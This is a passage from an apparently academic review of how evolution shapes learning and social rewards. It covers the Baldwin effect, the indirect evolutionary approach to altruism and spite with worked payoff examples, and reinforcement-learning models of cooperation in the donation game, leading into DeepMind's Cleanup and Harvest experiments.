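| 10 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% |

Selection for better genes is strongest when learning often succeeds but takes up a noticeable part of life. With only ten trials, hardly any agents find the solution, so starting a little closer to it rarely helps. With a million trials, almost all of them find it early in life, so starting closer makes little difference.

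According to Fernando and colleagues, Keesing and Stork found the same pattern in 1991 when they evolved the starting weights of neural networks that learned to recognise digits. Evolution was slow with too little learning, because better starting weights made too little difference to the result. It was also slow with too much learning, because networks learned well from any starting point. Varying the number of learning steps at random made innate ability evolve significantly faster, since some individuals always had too little time to compensate for poor starting weights.

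If the environment changes so that the right behaviour differs from one life to the next, no fixed behaviour can replace learning, but evolution can still make learning faster.

Cooperation, like learning, can make an incomplete set of genes useful. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, adds it to Hinton and Nowlan's account. If one hen warns of snakes and another knows how to scare them off, the flock is safe even though no hen has both skills. But if giving the warning lowers a hen's own fitness, a silent hen is just as safe from snakes without that loss, so the benefit to the flock does not explain how the warning could spread.

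### Inheriting what parents learned

Hinton and Nowlan argued that Lamarckian inheritance, which seems a faster way to make behaviour innate, is generally very hard to compute. To pass on a learned trait, an organism would need to work out which changes to its genes would produce that trait through development and learning. Artificial agents avoid this problem when they pass on their network weights directly.

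Fernando and colleagues compared the two kinds of inheritance in a simulated cheetah that learned to run by reinforcement learning. In both versions, evolution changed the starting weights and the settings of the learning algorithm. In the "Baldwinian" version, the weights returned to their inherited values before each of the ten episodes of a life, and offspring received those values with mutations. In the "Lamarckian" version, the weights carried over between episodes and then to the offspring. A third version, "Darwinian", had no learning.

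In one task, the cheetah had to match a target speed that rose by 0.2 with each episode. Lamarckian evolution did best and Baldwinian second, because the speed learned in one episode was a good starting point for the next. In the other task, the cheetah had to run forwards in one episode and backwards in the next. Baldwinian evolution did best here. Lamarckian evolution did worse than even Darwinian evolution, which has no learning, because the Lamarckian cheetahs got stuck running only backwards. This second comparison rests on five runs: two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one Darwinian. The Lamarckian cheetahs both inherited learned weights and kept them between episodes, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the failure.

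The settings of the learning algorithm also evolved differently. In the task with two directions, Baldwinian populations evolved learning rates of 0.005 to 0.01, while in Lamarckian populations the rates fell to 0.00001, the lowest value. Baldwinian evolution produced starting weights from which the cheetah could quickly learn either direction. It did not replace learning with instinct, which could not have succeeded in both.

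Evolution produced such a starting point in a simpler experiment, where networks had only five learning steps to fit a new sine wave in each task. The evolved networks already produced a sine wave before any learning, then adjusted it to match the target.

Fernando and colleagues evolved starting weights and learning settings but not the reward, so they did not test shielding. In experiments that do evolve rewards, copying learned weights could make shielding appear much sooner. Under Darwinian inheritance, selection takes many generations to build a good starting policy, and until then agents still have to learn good behaviour from the reward. Wang and colleagues copied policy weights along with reward networks, so a new agent could behave well at once even if it could never have learned to do so from its own reward. Training new agents from scratch with the evolved rewards would show whether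 those rewards can still produce the behaviour.

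## Can individual selection favour caring about others?

The selfish agents won in the generation worked through by hand, but they would have lost if each agent had been paired with its own type or credited with both players' payoffs. It is harder to explain how concern for others could spread when partners meet at random and an agent's own payoff alone determines how many copies it leaves. Economists have studied this case since the early 1990s, and whether such concern spreads depends mostly on what the players know about each other.

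Their method is the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Alger and Weibull (2018) survey the work that followed in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. Preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoff, and material payoff determines which preferences become more common. This is a two-timescale scheme with preferences in place of inherited rewards and material payoff as fitness. Theorists usually assume that players have already reached a Nash equilibrium, where each player's action is a best reply to the other's by that player's own preferences, instead of modelling how players learn. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone has it, rare mutants with a different preference earn less than the rest of the population.

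### When players know each other's preferences

Two players put effort into a joint project. If one puts in x and the other y, the first gets a material payoff of

x + kxy − x²/2

and the second gets the same with x and y exchanged. The last term is the cost of effort. When k is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive. When k is negative, they get in each other's way. Each player maximises its own payoff plus a times its partner's, and the weight a is inherited. A selfish player has a = 0, an altruistic one has a positive weight and a spiteful one a negative weight.

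Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the player's best reply:

x = 1 + sy, where s = k(1 + a).

With k = 1/4, a selfish player adds a quarter of a unit of effort for each unit its partner puts in, and a player with a = 1/3 adds a third.

Now let a rare mutant meet a resident whose best reply is y = 1 + tx. Each knows the other's weight, so they settle at some point on the resident's line, and the mutant's weight decides which point. Along that line, the mutant's payoff is

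x + kx(1 + tx) − x²/2 = (1 + k)x − (1/2 − kt)x²,

which is highest at x = (1 + k)/(1 − 2kt). If residents already put in this much when they meet each other, no mutant can improve on it. Two residents settle where x = 1 + tx, so x = 1/(1 − t). Setting the two expressions equal gives t = k/(1 − k), and since t = k(1 + a), the stable weight is

a = k/(1 − k).

This is 1/3 for k = 1/4 and −1/5 for k = −1/4. The table shows a player's own material payoff for k = 1/4:

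| Player's weight | Partner has a = 0 | Partner has a = 1/3 | Partner has a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0.889 | 0.930 | 1.020 |
| a = 1/3 | 0.893 | 0.938 | 1.040 |
| a = 1 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

A mutant with a = 1/3 in a selfish population earns 0.893, while the residents earn 0.889. The mutant works harder than is best for it, but its selfish partner responds by working harder too, which more than makes up for the mutant's extra effort. The partner earns even more (0.930), but few residents meet a mutant, so the residents' average barely changes. Mutants rarely meet each other, so their advantage doesn't come from each other's altruism. Weighting the partner's payoff as much as one's own would give the best joint result, but a player who does so loses out to players with a smaller weight.

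With k = −1/4, a spiteful player also works harder than is best for it, and this time its partner cuts back. A mutant with a = −1/5 earns 0.321 in a selfish population, where the others earn 0.320. Once everyone is spiteful, each player earns 0.3125, so selection has left the population worse off.

Bester and Güth's *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (1994) introduced this type of model. In the 1998 published version, the payoff is (b − x)x + cxy, and players put a weight λ on their own payoff and 1 − λ on the other's. The stable value is λ = 1 − c/2. Doubling the payoff in the worked example gives their formula with b = 2 and c = 2k, so λ = 1 − k, and the ratio of the two weights is again k/(1 − k). (Alger and Weibull give this ratio as c/2, but their own value of λ implies c/(2 − c).) Bolle and Possajennikov pointed out in 2000 that the model could not produce spite, because Bester and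 Güth did not allow negative weights.

### When preferences are hidden

Suppose nobody can tell what weight a partner has. In a large population with random pairing, a partner is almost certainly a resident, so everyone plays as they would against a resident. A mutant can no longer change its partner's effort, which stays at the resident level y. The mutant's material payoff, x + kxy − x²/2, is then highest at x = 1 + ky, which is what a selfish player chooses, so the stable weight is a = 0 for any k.

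When k = 1/4, residents with a = 1/3 put in 1.5 each and earn 0.938. A selfish mutant puts in 1.375 and earns 0.945, so selfishness spreads and the average payoff falls towards 0.889.

The stable weight changes gradually between the two cases. If players learn each other's weights in half of all pairs, and in the other half learn nothing and treat their partner as a typical resident, the same calculation gives a stable weight of about 0.15 for k = 1/4.

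Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) showed that the result for hidden preferences is much more general. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) extended it to two-player games with finitely many actions, where mutants can have any preferences over outcomes. When preferences are hidden, a population can be stable only if its members play a Nash equilibrium of the material game, as selfish players would. Alger and Weibull prove a similar result for larger groups and continuous actions, where selfishness is stable against every preference that leads to different behaviour, and those other preferences are unstable.

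The result requires a large population, random pairing and hidden preferences. If carriers of a rare preference meet each other more often than they would by chance, some concern for others can be stable even when preferences are hidden.

### Preferences as commitments

Altruism and spite succeed in the worked example because they are commitments. A selfish player would like its partner to believe that it will work hard, but it would cut back if it could do so unnoticed. An altruist wants to work hard, so its partner can count on it. Economists trace this idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work, and Robert Frank later argued that emotions may commit people in this way. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Guth, 1995) applied the idea to retaliation. Retaliating cannot undo the damage, but individuals with an incentive to retaliate can still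 have more reproductive success.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, studied games in which players see each other's preferences perfectly and choose from a continuous range of actions. They proved that in almost every such game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences away from its actual payoff, some amount of that distortion raises the payoff. If preferences that earn higher payoffs spread, the population therefore does not converge to pure payoff maximisation.

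In the proof, a small distortion affects the player's payoff in two ways. The player's own action moves slightly away from the best one, but near a maximum this barely lowers the payoff. The partner's action also changes slightly, and because the partner was not choosing it to maximise the player's payoff, the effect is proportionally larger. In the worked example with k = 1/4, a weight of 0.01 lowers a player's payoff by about 0.000006 through its own action and raises it by about 0.0003 through a selfish partner's response.

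This theorem rules out pure selfishness but does not favour altruism in particular, because the beneficial distortion may be spite or overconfidence. For the weight a, Alger and Weibull find that altruism evolves when one player's effort makes more effort worthwhile for the other, spite evolves when it makes less effort worthwhile, and selfishness is stable when it makes no difference. They suggest that hunting big game, which requires teamwork, could sustain more altruism than gathering scarce food, where people must walk further if others have already picked the nearest berries.

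The donation game belongs to the last category. The cost and benefit of cooperating don't depend on what the partner does, so a selfish agent defects even when it knows its partner is an altruist. An altruist therefore gains nothing from being recognised, and the selfish agents in the hand-run generation would have won even if all ten agents had known each other's rewards.

Visible commitment can also help bullies. In Alger and Weibull's hawk-dove game, two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 2 each, and a hawk gets 4 against a dove, which gets nothing. Selfish players who meet each other play hawk two thirds of the time and earn 2/3 on average. A mutant bully that always wants to play hawk, and is known to, makes selfish players play dove and earns 4 against them. As bullies become more common, they fight each other more often. In the stable mixture, ten in thirteen individuals are bullies.

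### Which preferences can mutation produce?

In the worked example, mutants differ from residents only in the weight they put on the partner's payoff. Allowing other preferences can change the result. Alger and Weibull give a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In a selfish population, everyone defects and earns 1. Mutants that value mutual cooperation at 7 instead of 2, but otherwise care only about their own payoff, also defect against selfish players and earn 1. But they can cooperate with each other and earn 2. This works only if they coordinate, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium between two mutants.

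Dekel and colleagues generalised this argument. When players can see each other's preferences and any preference can arise, a population that earns less than the best symmetric outcome is not stable, because mutants can treat residents exactly as residents treat each other and earn more among themselves. Game theorists call this a secret handshake. In Alger and Weibull's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can be stable but mutual defection cannot. The altruists with a = 1/3 are also vulnerable to such mutants, since they earn 0.938 when 1 is possible.

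In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton added mutants that always take the same action, whatever their partner prefers. In the worked example, a mutant that always puts in an effort of 1.5 earns exactly as much as the residents in a population with a = 1/3, so selection does not remove it. The altruistic weight is then no longer uniquely stable. If working out a best reply also lowers a player's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy is to always take the action that two selfish players would choose, which here is an effort of 4/3.

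However, individuals usually face more than one kind of situation, and a preference, unlike a fixed action, can guide behaviour in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten that played two versions of Bester and Güth's game. A strategy received a small penalty for each action it had to store. When this penalty was large enough, players with a single weight on the partner's payoff took over. For this to happen, the penalty per action had to be much larger than the penalty for working out best replies. They acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but argue that learning a separate rule for every situation could be demanding. In runs where 90% of the games had negative externalities (c = −0.5) and the rest had positive ones (c = 0.5), the weight that evolved gave nearly the lowest total payoff.

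### Counterfeit concern and reading behaviour

If partners respond to visible altruism, a player can gain by looking altruistic without being so. In the population with a = 1/3 and k = 1/4, a selfish mutant that displays a weight of 1/3 puts in 1.375 while its partners put in 1.5, and it earns 0.945 instead of 0.938. A selfish mutant has the same advantage when preferences are hidden. As fakers spread, the display becomes a worse predictor of what a player will do, so partners have less reason to respond to it. Real altruists then lose the benefit that had made up for their extra effort. Visible concern can therefore last only if faking it is difficult or reduces fitness, or if others can detect the fakes. Heller and Mohlin modelled this in 2019 by letting preferences evolve together with the cognitive ability to signal false ones, and DiGiovanni and colleagues report that the stable outcomes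 in that model depend on how much the ability reduces fitness.

Partners can also respond to behaviour instead of signals. In the worked example, a player's best reply depends only on the other's effort, so neither needs to know the other's preferences. Suppose an altruist with a = 1/3 joins a selfish partner who is putting in 1.333, and each keeps adjusting to what the other just did. After two rounds, both are within 0.001 of their equilibrium efforts. A selfish player would have to put in the extra effort to pass for an altruist.

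The altruist benefits only if the pair stays together long enough for the partner to adjust. Until the partner responds, the altruist earns 0.883, less than the 0.889 it would get by being selfish. Once the partner has adjusted, it earns 0.893. The advantage also depends on selfish players being short-sighted. A selfish player that anticipated its partner's response would put in 1.429 and earn very slightly more than the altruist. Altruism can thus partly make up for a lack of foresight, much as a bonus for unexplored corridors made up for the bird's poor memory in the worm world.

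DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players know each other's preferences. They justify this with older results showing that, under certain conditions, players in repeated games who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to predict each other accurately. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which players observe preferences with some noise and selfishness still does not take over. They could not prove this in general, because games with such uncertainty often have many equilibria close together.

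A wrong belief can have the same effect as altruism. With k = 1/4, a selfish player who is convinced that k is 1/3 replies with x = 1 + y/3, exactly like an altruist with a = 1/3. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) studies selection on such beliefs. Individuals inherit a model of the world, which may exclude the truth, and fit it to their experience. A flawed model that still allows learning can succeed where a fixed false belief fails, because its carriers reach different conclusions in different games. One example resembles an illusion of control, in which players think that only their own actions affect the outcome. He and Libgober assume that players can tell which group an opponent belongs to, so this type of commitment also depends on recognition.

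### Can evolved altruism solve every two-strategy game?

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, make the much stronger claim that evolvable altruism can lead to "robust and universal cooperation" across all classes of two-player, two-strategy games. Each individual inherits a number δ between 0 and 1 and maximises 1 − δ times its own payoff plus δ times its partner's. Everyone knows everyone else's δ, and each pair plays a Nash equilibrium of the game with these weighted payoffs. Individuals reproduce according to their material payoffs, and random mutations change δ. The main simulations start with 10,000 completely selfish individuals.

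The standard notation for the payoffs is R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. A player prefers cooperating with a cooperator if δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and prefers cooperating even with a defector if δ is above (P − S)/(T − S). With T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, these thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2. Players below 0.1 always defect and those above 0.2 always cooperate. Those in between are conditional cooperators, who cooperate with unconditional cooperators and defect against defectors. Two conditional cooperators have more than one equilibrium, and Salahshour and Couzin have them randomise in that case. At δ = 0.15 each cooperates half the time, which gives these average payoffs:

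| Player | Partner always defects | Partner is conditional (δ = 0.15) | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Conditional (δ = 0.15) | 1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Conditional cooperators can spread among defectors, because they lose nothing when they meet defectors and do better when they meet each other. Unconditional cooperators then do even better, because they never fail to coordinate, but once they are common, defectors can exploit them. In the simulations, the three types rise and fall in cycles, so cooperation evolves but does not become universal. Placing individuals on a grid, where they play only their neighbours, dampens the cycles but barely changes the average level of cooperation.

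Even this happens only in prisoner's dilemmas where R + P > T + S. Otherwise the second threshold is not above the first, and conditional cooperators cannot exist. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, R must be above 4. Below that, defectors take over. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, R + P and T + S are both 2, so the two thresholds coincide at δ = 1/4 (w = 1/3 in the hand-run example) and defectors win.

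The model does better in the stag hunt, where the best reply is to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. There the whole population becomes cooperative. In the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as hawk-dove, the result depends on how pairs choose among equilibria. If they randomise, the population evolves just enough altruism to cooperate unconditionally. If they settle on an equilibrium without randomising, the evolved population forms pairs in which one player cooperates and the other defects.

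All of these results assume perfect information. Salahshour and Couzin call this assumption crucial and suggest it could hold in small groups or where reputations circulate, but they leave uncertainty about other people's preferences to future work. A defector that could pass for someone with δ = 0.3 would get 5 from both conditional and unconditional cooperators, more than anyone else in the population gets from them. If players could not observe δ at all, the result of Dekel and colleagues would apply, and a stable population playing the prisoner's dilemma would defect.

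## Which rewards evolve when players learn by trial and error?

In models of preference evolution, players usually know each other's preferences and play an equilibrium from the start. In *Learning to Cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2018) instead modelled players who know neither their partners' preferences nor the rules of the game. They learn by repeating actions that brought rewards and avoiding actions that brought punishments. Natural selection acts on which outcomes the players find rewarding.

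### Four inherited numbers

The model pairs individuals at random from a large population, and each pair plays many rounds of the donation game. Every individual inherits a number, called a utility, for each of the four outcomes of a round: u(CC), u(CD), u(DC) and u(DD). The first letter is the individual's own action and the second is its partner's. A positive utility is a reward and a negative one is a punishment.

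Each player keeps a value V for cooperating and another for defecting. After a round in which it took action a and its partner took action a′, it updates the value of a:

V(a) → V(a) + α u(a, a′).

The value of the other action stays the same. The learning rate α shrinks from round to round, so early experience matters most and behaviour settles within a lifetime. The probability of cooperating in the next round is

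p = exp(θV(C)) / [exp(θV(C)) + exp(θV(D))],

where θ determines how closely choices follow the values. When θ is zero the player tosses a coin, and when θ is large it nearly always picks the action with the higher value. Fitness is the average payoff in terms of b and c once learning has settled.

Take two players whose utilities equal the payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1, which are 2, −1, 3 and 0. Let θ be 1, let both values start at zero, and let the learning rate be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in the first three rounds. Both players start with a 50% chance of cooperating. The table follows the same pair through two possible histories:

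| Round | Lucky history | Each player's chance of cooperating next | Unlucky history | Player 1's chance next | Player 2's chance next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both cooperate | 73% | 1 defects, 2 cooperates | 18% | 38% |
| 2 | both cooperate | 84% | both defect | 18% | 38% |
| 3 | both cooperate | 90% | 1 defects, 2 cooperates | 10% | 32% |

In the lucky history, cooperation becomes a habit even though defecting would have earned 3 instead of 2. These learners add up rewards instead of averaging them, so a rewarding action gains value each time they use it, and they may never find out that the alternative is better. Q-learning would lead the same players to defect if they explored enough and considered only the current round.

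For long interactions, Dridi and Akçay approximate learning with a differential equation. If the partner cooperates with probability q, then

dp/dt = θp(1 − p)[p U(C) − (1 − p) U(D)],

where U(C) = q u(CC) + (1 − q) u(CD), and U(D) is the corresponding average for defecting. The weights p and 1 − p inside the brackets appear because players update only the action they take. For the pair in the table, if both cooperate with the same probability p, the bracket equals 2p(3p − 2), so cooperation grows only once p exceeds two thirds.

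The equation also gives a simple rule for predicting what a pair can learn. An outcome in which each player always takes the same action is stable if it has positive utility for both players. If either player finds it punishing, that player starts to change its behaviour.

### Which types invade which

Dridi and Akçay first compared four types:

- The realistic type has utilities with the same signs as the payoffs.
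- The other-regarding type finds only the outcomes in which it cooperates rewarding, since those are the ones in which its partner gains.
- The selfish type finds only the outcomes in which it defects rewarding.
- The manipulator finds only the outcomes in which its partner cooperates rewarding. It differs from the realistic type in that it finds mutual defection punishing instead of neutral.

Two realistic players can settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection. A realistic player and an other-regarding one can settle on mutual cooperation, or the realistic player can exploit the other. A manipulator facing a constant defector finds both actions punishing, so it never settles on one and cooperates a fraction m = u(DD)/[u(CD) + u(DD)] of the time.

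No general formula gives the chance that a pair with two possible outcomes ends up cooperating, so Dridi and Akçay leave these chances open. Suppose for illustration that they are all one half, and that m is also one half. With b = 3 and c = 1, their fitness formulas give these payoffs to the type in each row:

| | Realistic partner | Other-regarding partner | Manipulator partner | Selfish partner |
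|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Other-regarding | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Manipulator | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Selfish | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each column shows how rare mutants would do in a population of one type. Every other type does better than other-regarding residents. Realistic mutants can invade a selfish population because they learn to defect against the residents, and so do as well as them, but sometimes cooperate with each other. This works like the secret handshake, except that the mutants don't need to recognise anyone. Realistic and manipulator populations both resist all three alternatives in this example, so which one evolves depends on the starting population.

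Different probabilities of cooperation can change the result. Other-regarding mutants invade a realistic population if realistic players cooperate with them with probability greater than s + (1 − s)c/b, where s is the probability that two realistic players cooperate. This threshold is two thirds in the example. Manipulators can invade the realistic population if more than 60% of their pairings with realistic players end in cooperation. Both realistic and selfish mutants can invade a manipulator population if m exceeds 1 − c/b, because defecting against manipulators then earns more than cooperating with them. Other-regarding players can persist only in a mixture that includes realistic ones.

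### Letting all four utilities evolve

In their simulations, Dridi and Akçay let mutation change the four utilities freely between −10 and 10. Mutants appeared one at a time in a uniform population and either took it over or disappeared. Pairs played 150 rounds, and the chance of learning to cooperate now depended on the utilities themselves. Of the 16 possible patterns of signs, six were consistently common, each taking up more than 10% of the time:

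| Pattern | u(CC) | u(CD) | u(DC) | u(DD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid sucker's payoff | + | − | + | + |
| Matcher | + | − | − | + |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |
| Pareto | + | − | − | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |
| Anti-cooperation | − | + | + | + |

The top four patterns reward mutual cooperation and punish being exploited, which means cooperating with a partner who defects. Agents with these patterns can learn to cooperate with willing partners without tolerating defectors. The purely other-regarding pattern, which also rewards being exploited, is not among the six.

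"Avoid sucker's payoff" was most successful when the benefit of cooperation was small relative to the cost. As the benefit grew, more of the other patterns could invade it, and cooperation became more frequent. The selfish pattern accounted for about 15–20% of the time at every benefit-to-cost ratio and was the most common pattern at high ratios. Of the six patterns, only "avoid sucker's payoff" and the matcher could invade the selfish one.

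Shortening the game to 50 rounds changed little. With only ten rounds, the selfish pattern was the most common at every ratio. Players that could learn either to cooperate or to defect took too long to learn to defect against selfish partners, who quickly learned to defect against anyone.

In another set of simulations, each player's utility was calculated from both players' payoffs, and selection changed three weights in the formula. These weights applied to the partner's payoff, the product of the two payoffs (after adding a constant to make both positive), and the difference between the two payoffs. When the benefit was low, players evolved to dislike their partners' gains. Above a threshold benefit, the weight on the product rose to about 0.5, a form of concern for others that is strongest when both do well. But mutual cooperation did not become more common. Most of these players found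 all four outcomes rewarding, including being exploited, and could settle on any of them, so more pairs ended up with one cooperator and one defector.

### Selfish learners against fairer ones

Learners can also adjust how they respond to a partner, not just how often they cooperate. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) model a player's strategy as five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At each learning step, a player considers a small random change to its strategy. A selfish learner accepts the change if doing so raises its own long-run payoff against its partner's current strategy.

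Under the competing rule, fairness-mediated team learning, a player tries either to raise the sum of the two payoffs or to reduce the difference between them. If the difference is d, the player pursues the larger sum with probability exp(−d²/2σ²) and the smaller difference otherwise. In the donation game σ is 0.1, so a player pursues the larger sum 61% of the time when payoffs differ by 0.1, but only 1% when they differ by 0.3.

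With b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of selfish pairs ended up cooperating, and most of the rest defected. When at least one player was a team learner, most pairs cooperated. If both players start by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the sum. If it learns to cooperate mainly after its partner has cooperated, the selfish partner also earns more by cooperating. The fairness objective keeps the team learner from giving too much away. Players who pursued only the larger sum tended to cooperate unconditionally while their selfish partners defected, and those who pursued only equality got equal but low payoffs.

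McAvoy and colleagues then put both rules in one population, where the rule with the higher average payoff spread. The outcome depended on how many learning steps players took before selection acted on their payoffs. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning won. With somewhat more, either rule could win if it was common enough at the start. With about 60 or more, team learning took over even from a small initial share.

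In a mixed pair, the selfish learner always does at least as well as the team learner. But team learners can still spread, like the rare altruists in the joint project, because a team learner paired with a selfish learner earns more than a selfish learner paired with another selfish learner.

Given enough learning time, team learning also won in the stag hunt and in every prisoner's dilemma that McAvoy and colleagues tried. In one of these, players did best by taking turns to exploit each other, and pairs with a team learner usually learned to do so. Selfish learning could survive in some snowdrift games and in the hero game, where players do best by choosing different actions but disagree about who should take which. Selfish learners already reach a high total payoff in these games. They may divide it unequally, but this does not put them at a disadvantage because selection depends on average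 payoff.

The simulations included only two learning rules, so they show that selfish learning is unstable but not that team learning would survive every possible mutant. McAvoy and colleagues also chose σ separately for each game, largely to maximise the team learner's payoff, although using one value for all games gave similar results. Team learners, unlike players in Dridi and Akçay's model, need to be able to tell whether a change would help or harm their partner.

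To compare the rules with human behaviour, McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against computer programs, without knowing that their opponents were programs. Under both a strongly generous program and a strongly extortionate one, participants earned most by always cooperating. The programs' published rules imply these long-run earnings per round:

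| Program | Participant always cooperates | Program's earnings | Participant always defects | Program's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 30 cents | 30 cents | 22 cents | 7 cents |
| Extortionate | 19 cents | 37 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |

A participant who switches from constant defection to constant cooperation earns about 8 cents more against the generous program and 9 cents more against the extortionate one, so selfish learning predicts that cooperation will rise against both. Participants cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds against either program. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time against the generous program but only 33.3% of the time against the extortionate one.

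The difference was smaller for milder versions of the programs, and it disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer. The results fit a concern for fairness, but they would also fit rewards that punish being exploited, like those in Dridi and Akçay's simulations. A participant who always cooperated with the extortionate program would be exploited in about a third of rounds.

### When the learning process evolves

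Selection can also change how individuals learn without changing their rewards. *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) compared trial-and-error learners with learners that also work out what their unused actions would have earned. Learners that considered unused actions tended to win when partners changed every round. With the same partner throughout, trial-and-error learning could win in cooperative interactions, even when the extra reasoning carried no penalty. In the donation game, a learner that considers unused actions always sees that defection would have earned c more in that round, so it cannot fall into the habit of cooperating as the lucky pair did.

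In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) let selection act on how random learning is. Their players occasionally reconsider their action and switch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the resulting change in their own payoff. Players inherit the sensitivity β. When β is zero, they switch at random, and when it is very large, they switch only if they gain.

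In most prisoner's dilemmas, β increased without limit. More sensitive players were better at finding the profitable action, which was defection, so the population's average payoff fell. The exceptions were games in which players gained little by exploiting a cooperator.

In many snowdrift games, β stopped at a finite value. It settled at about 5.6 in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives both 0, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 1.5 while the cooperator gets 0.1. If a noisy learner with β = 2 is the one getting 0.1, it switches to defection 45% of the time when it reconsiders, because switching loses it only 0.1. Its more sensitive partner then usually responds by cooperating, which gives the noisy learner 1.5. The noisy learner then switches back only 27% of the time when it reconsiders. Noise therefore helps it reach the outcome it prefers, much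 as a visible commitment would. In some stag hunts, the population split into a group that acted almost at random and a group of highly sensitive learners.

Couto and colleagues also tested four other learning rules and, for each one, found games in which a finite sensitivity is stable. Learning that looks imperfect may therefore be an adaptation to other learners, even if better learning has no inherent drawback.

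Selection can also make individuals less cooperative by distorting the rewards they learn from. Leimar and McNamara (2019), in *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, studied groups whose members learn how much to invest in a joint project. Individuals can evolve to overestimate the cost of investing and therefore invest less. Learning responds to immediate rewards, but the other members partly make up for one member's shortfall over several rounds. Overestimating the cost lets an individual benefit from this response without foreseeing it.

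### Patience as an alternative to social rewards

Players in Dridi and Akçay's model have no memory of the previous round when they choose, and they give no weight to later rounds. The Q-learners of Geng and colleagues remember the previous round and give weight to later ones, so they can keep cooperating even when their own payoff is their only reward.

If b = 3, c = 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and both players use win-stay, lose-shift, continued cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A player who defects once gets 3 in that round and nothing in the next, when both defect. Both then cooperate again, so the total is 3 + 0.81 × 20 = 19.2, which is less than 20. A player with γ = 0 would defect because it would compare only the immediate rewards, 3 and 2. Adding a bonus of more than 1 to the reward for mutual cooperation would make this player cooperate, as would a high enough γ.

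Self-interest can also support cooperation between strangers. If players see a partner's reputation with probability v, cooperating only with partners who have a good reputation is stable when γv > c/b. With γ = 0.9, players must see reputations in more than 37% of encounters. The condition assumes that players always defect against partners with a bad reputation and learn only how to treat those with a good one.

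These results seem to conflict with those of McAvoy and colleagues, whose selfish learners also remembered the previous round and valued the future almost as much as the present, yet rarely cooperated. The size of the benefit partly explains the difference. With b = 2 and c = 1, Geng and colleagues' condition for win-stay, lose-shift requires γ to exceed 1, which is impossible. Geng and colleagues' simulations of the repeated game used b = 5, which lowers the threshold to 0.25.

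Exploration also affects whether learners come to cooperate. McAvoy and colleagues found that two selfish learners who started by defecting kept defecting, however large the benefit of cooperation. They accepted only changes that raised their payoff against the partner's current strategy, and cooperating with a constant defector never raises it. Geng and colleagues' learners also started with defection as their preferred action, but they tried many random actions early on and learned from small samples of experience. The resulting fluctuations moved them from defection to cooperation.

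Learners can therefore cooperate without social rewards, but these rewards can help when learners are short-sighted, when the benefit of cooperating is too small for patience to be enough, or when learners get stuck in mutual defection. Geng and colleagues show which behaviours are stable under learning, but not which rewards or discount factors selection would favour. If patience could evolve alongside the four utilities, selection might favour more patience instead of a reward for mutual cooperation, but neither model tests this.

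## How have deep reinforcement learners evolved cooperative rewards?

The players in Dridi and Akçay's model choose between two actions and inherit four numbers. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with several layers, and its only input is often an image of the agent's surroundings. Cooperating in such settings takes a long sequence of moves, such as walking to a river, cleaning it and walking back, and the agent has to discover the whole sequence before it can learn whether it was worthwhile. Wang and colleagues at DeepMind ran the main experiment on evolving rewards for such agents. They released it as a preprint in 2018 and presented it in 2019 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

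### Cleanup and Harvest

The experiment uses two games, each with five players on a grid and episodes of 1,000 steps. Players get one point per apple and see only a 15 × 15 window around themselves. They can also tag each other, which deducts 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target. Players can use tagging to punish free-riders, but they can also tag anyone else.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate body of water. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a critical level they stop growing. Each episode begins with no apples and too much waste for any to grow, so nobody can eat until someone leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns no points, and the apples it produces go to whoever is in the field, so each player does better when others clean.

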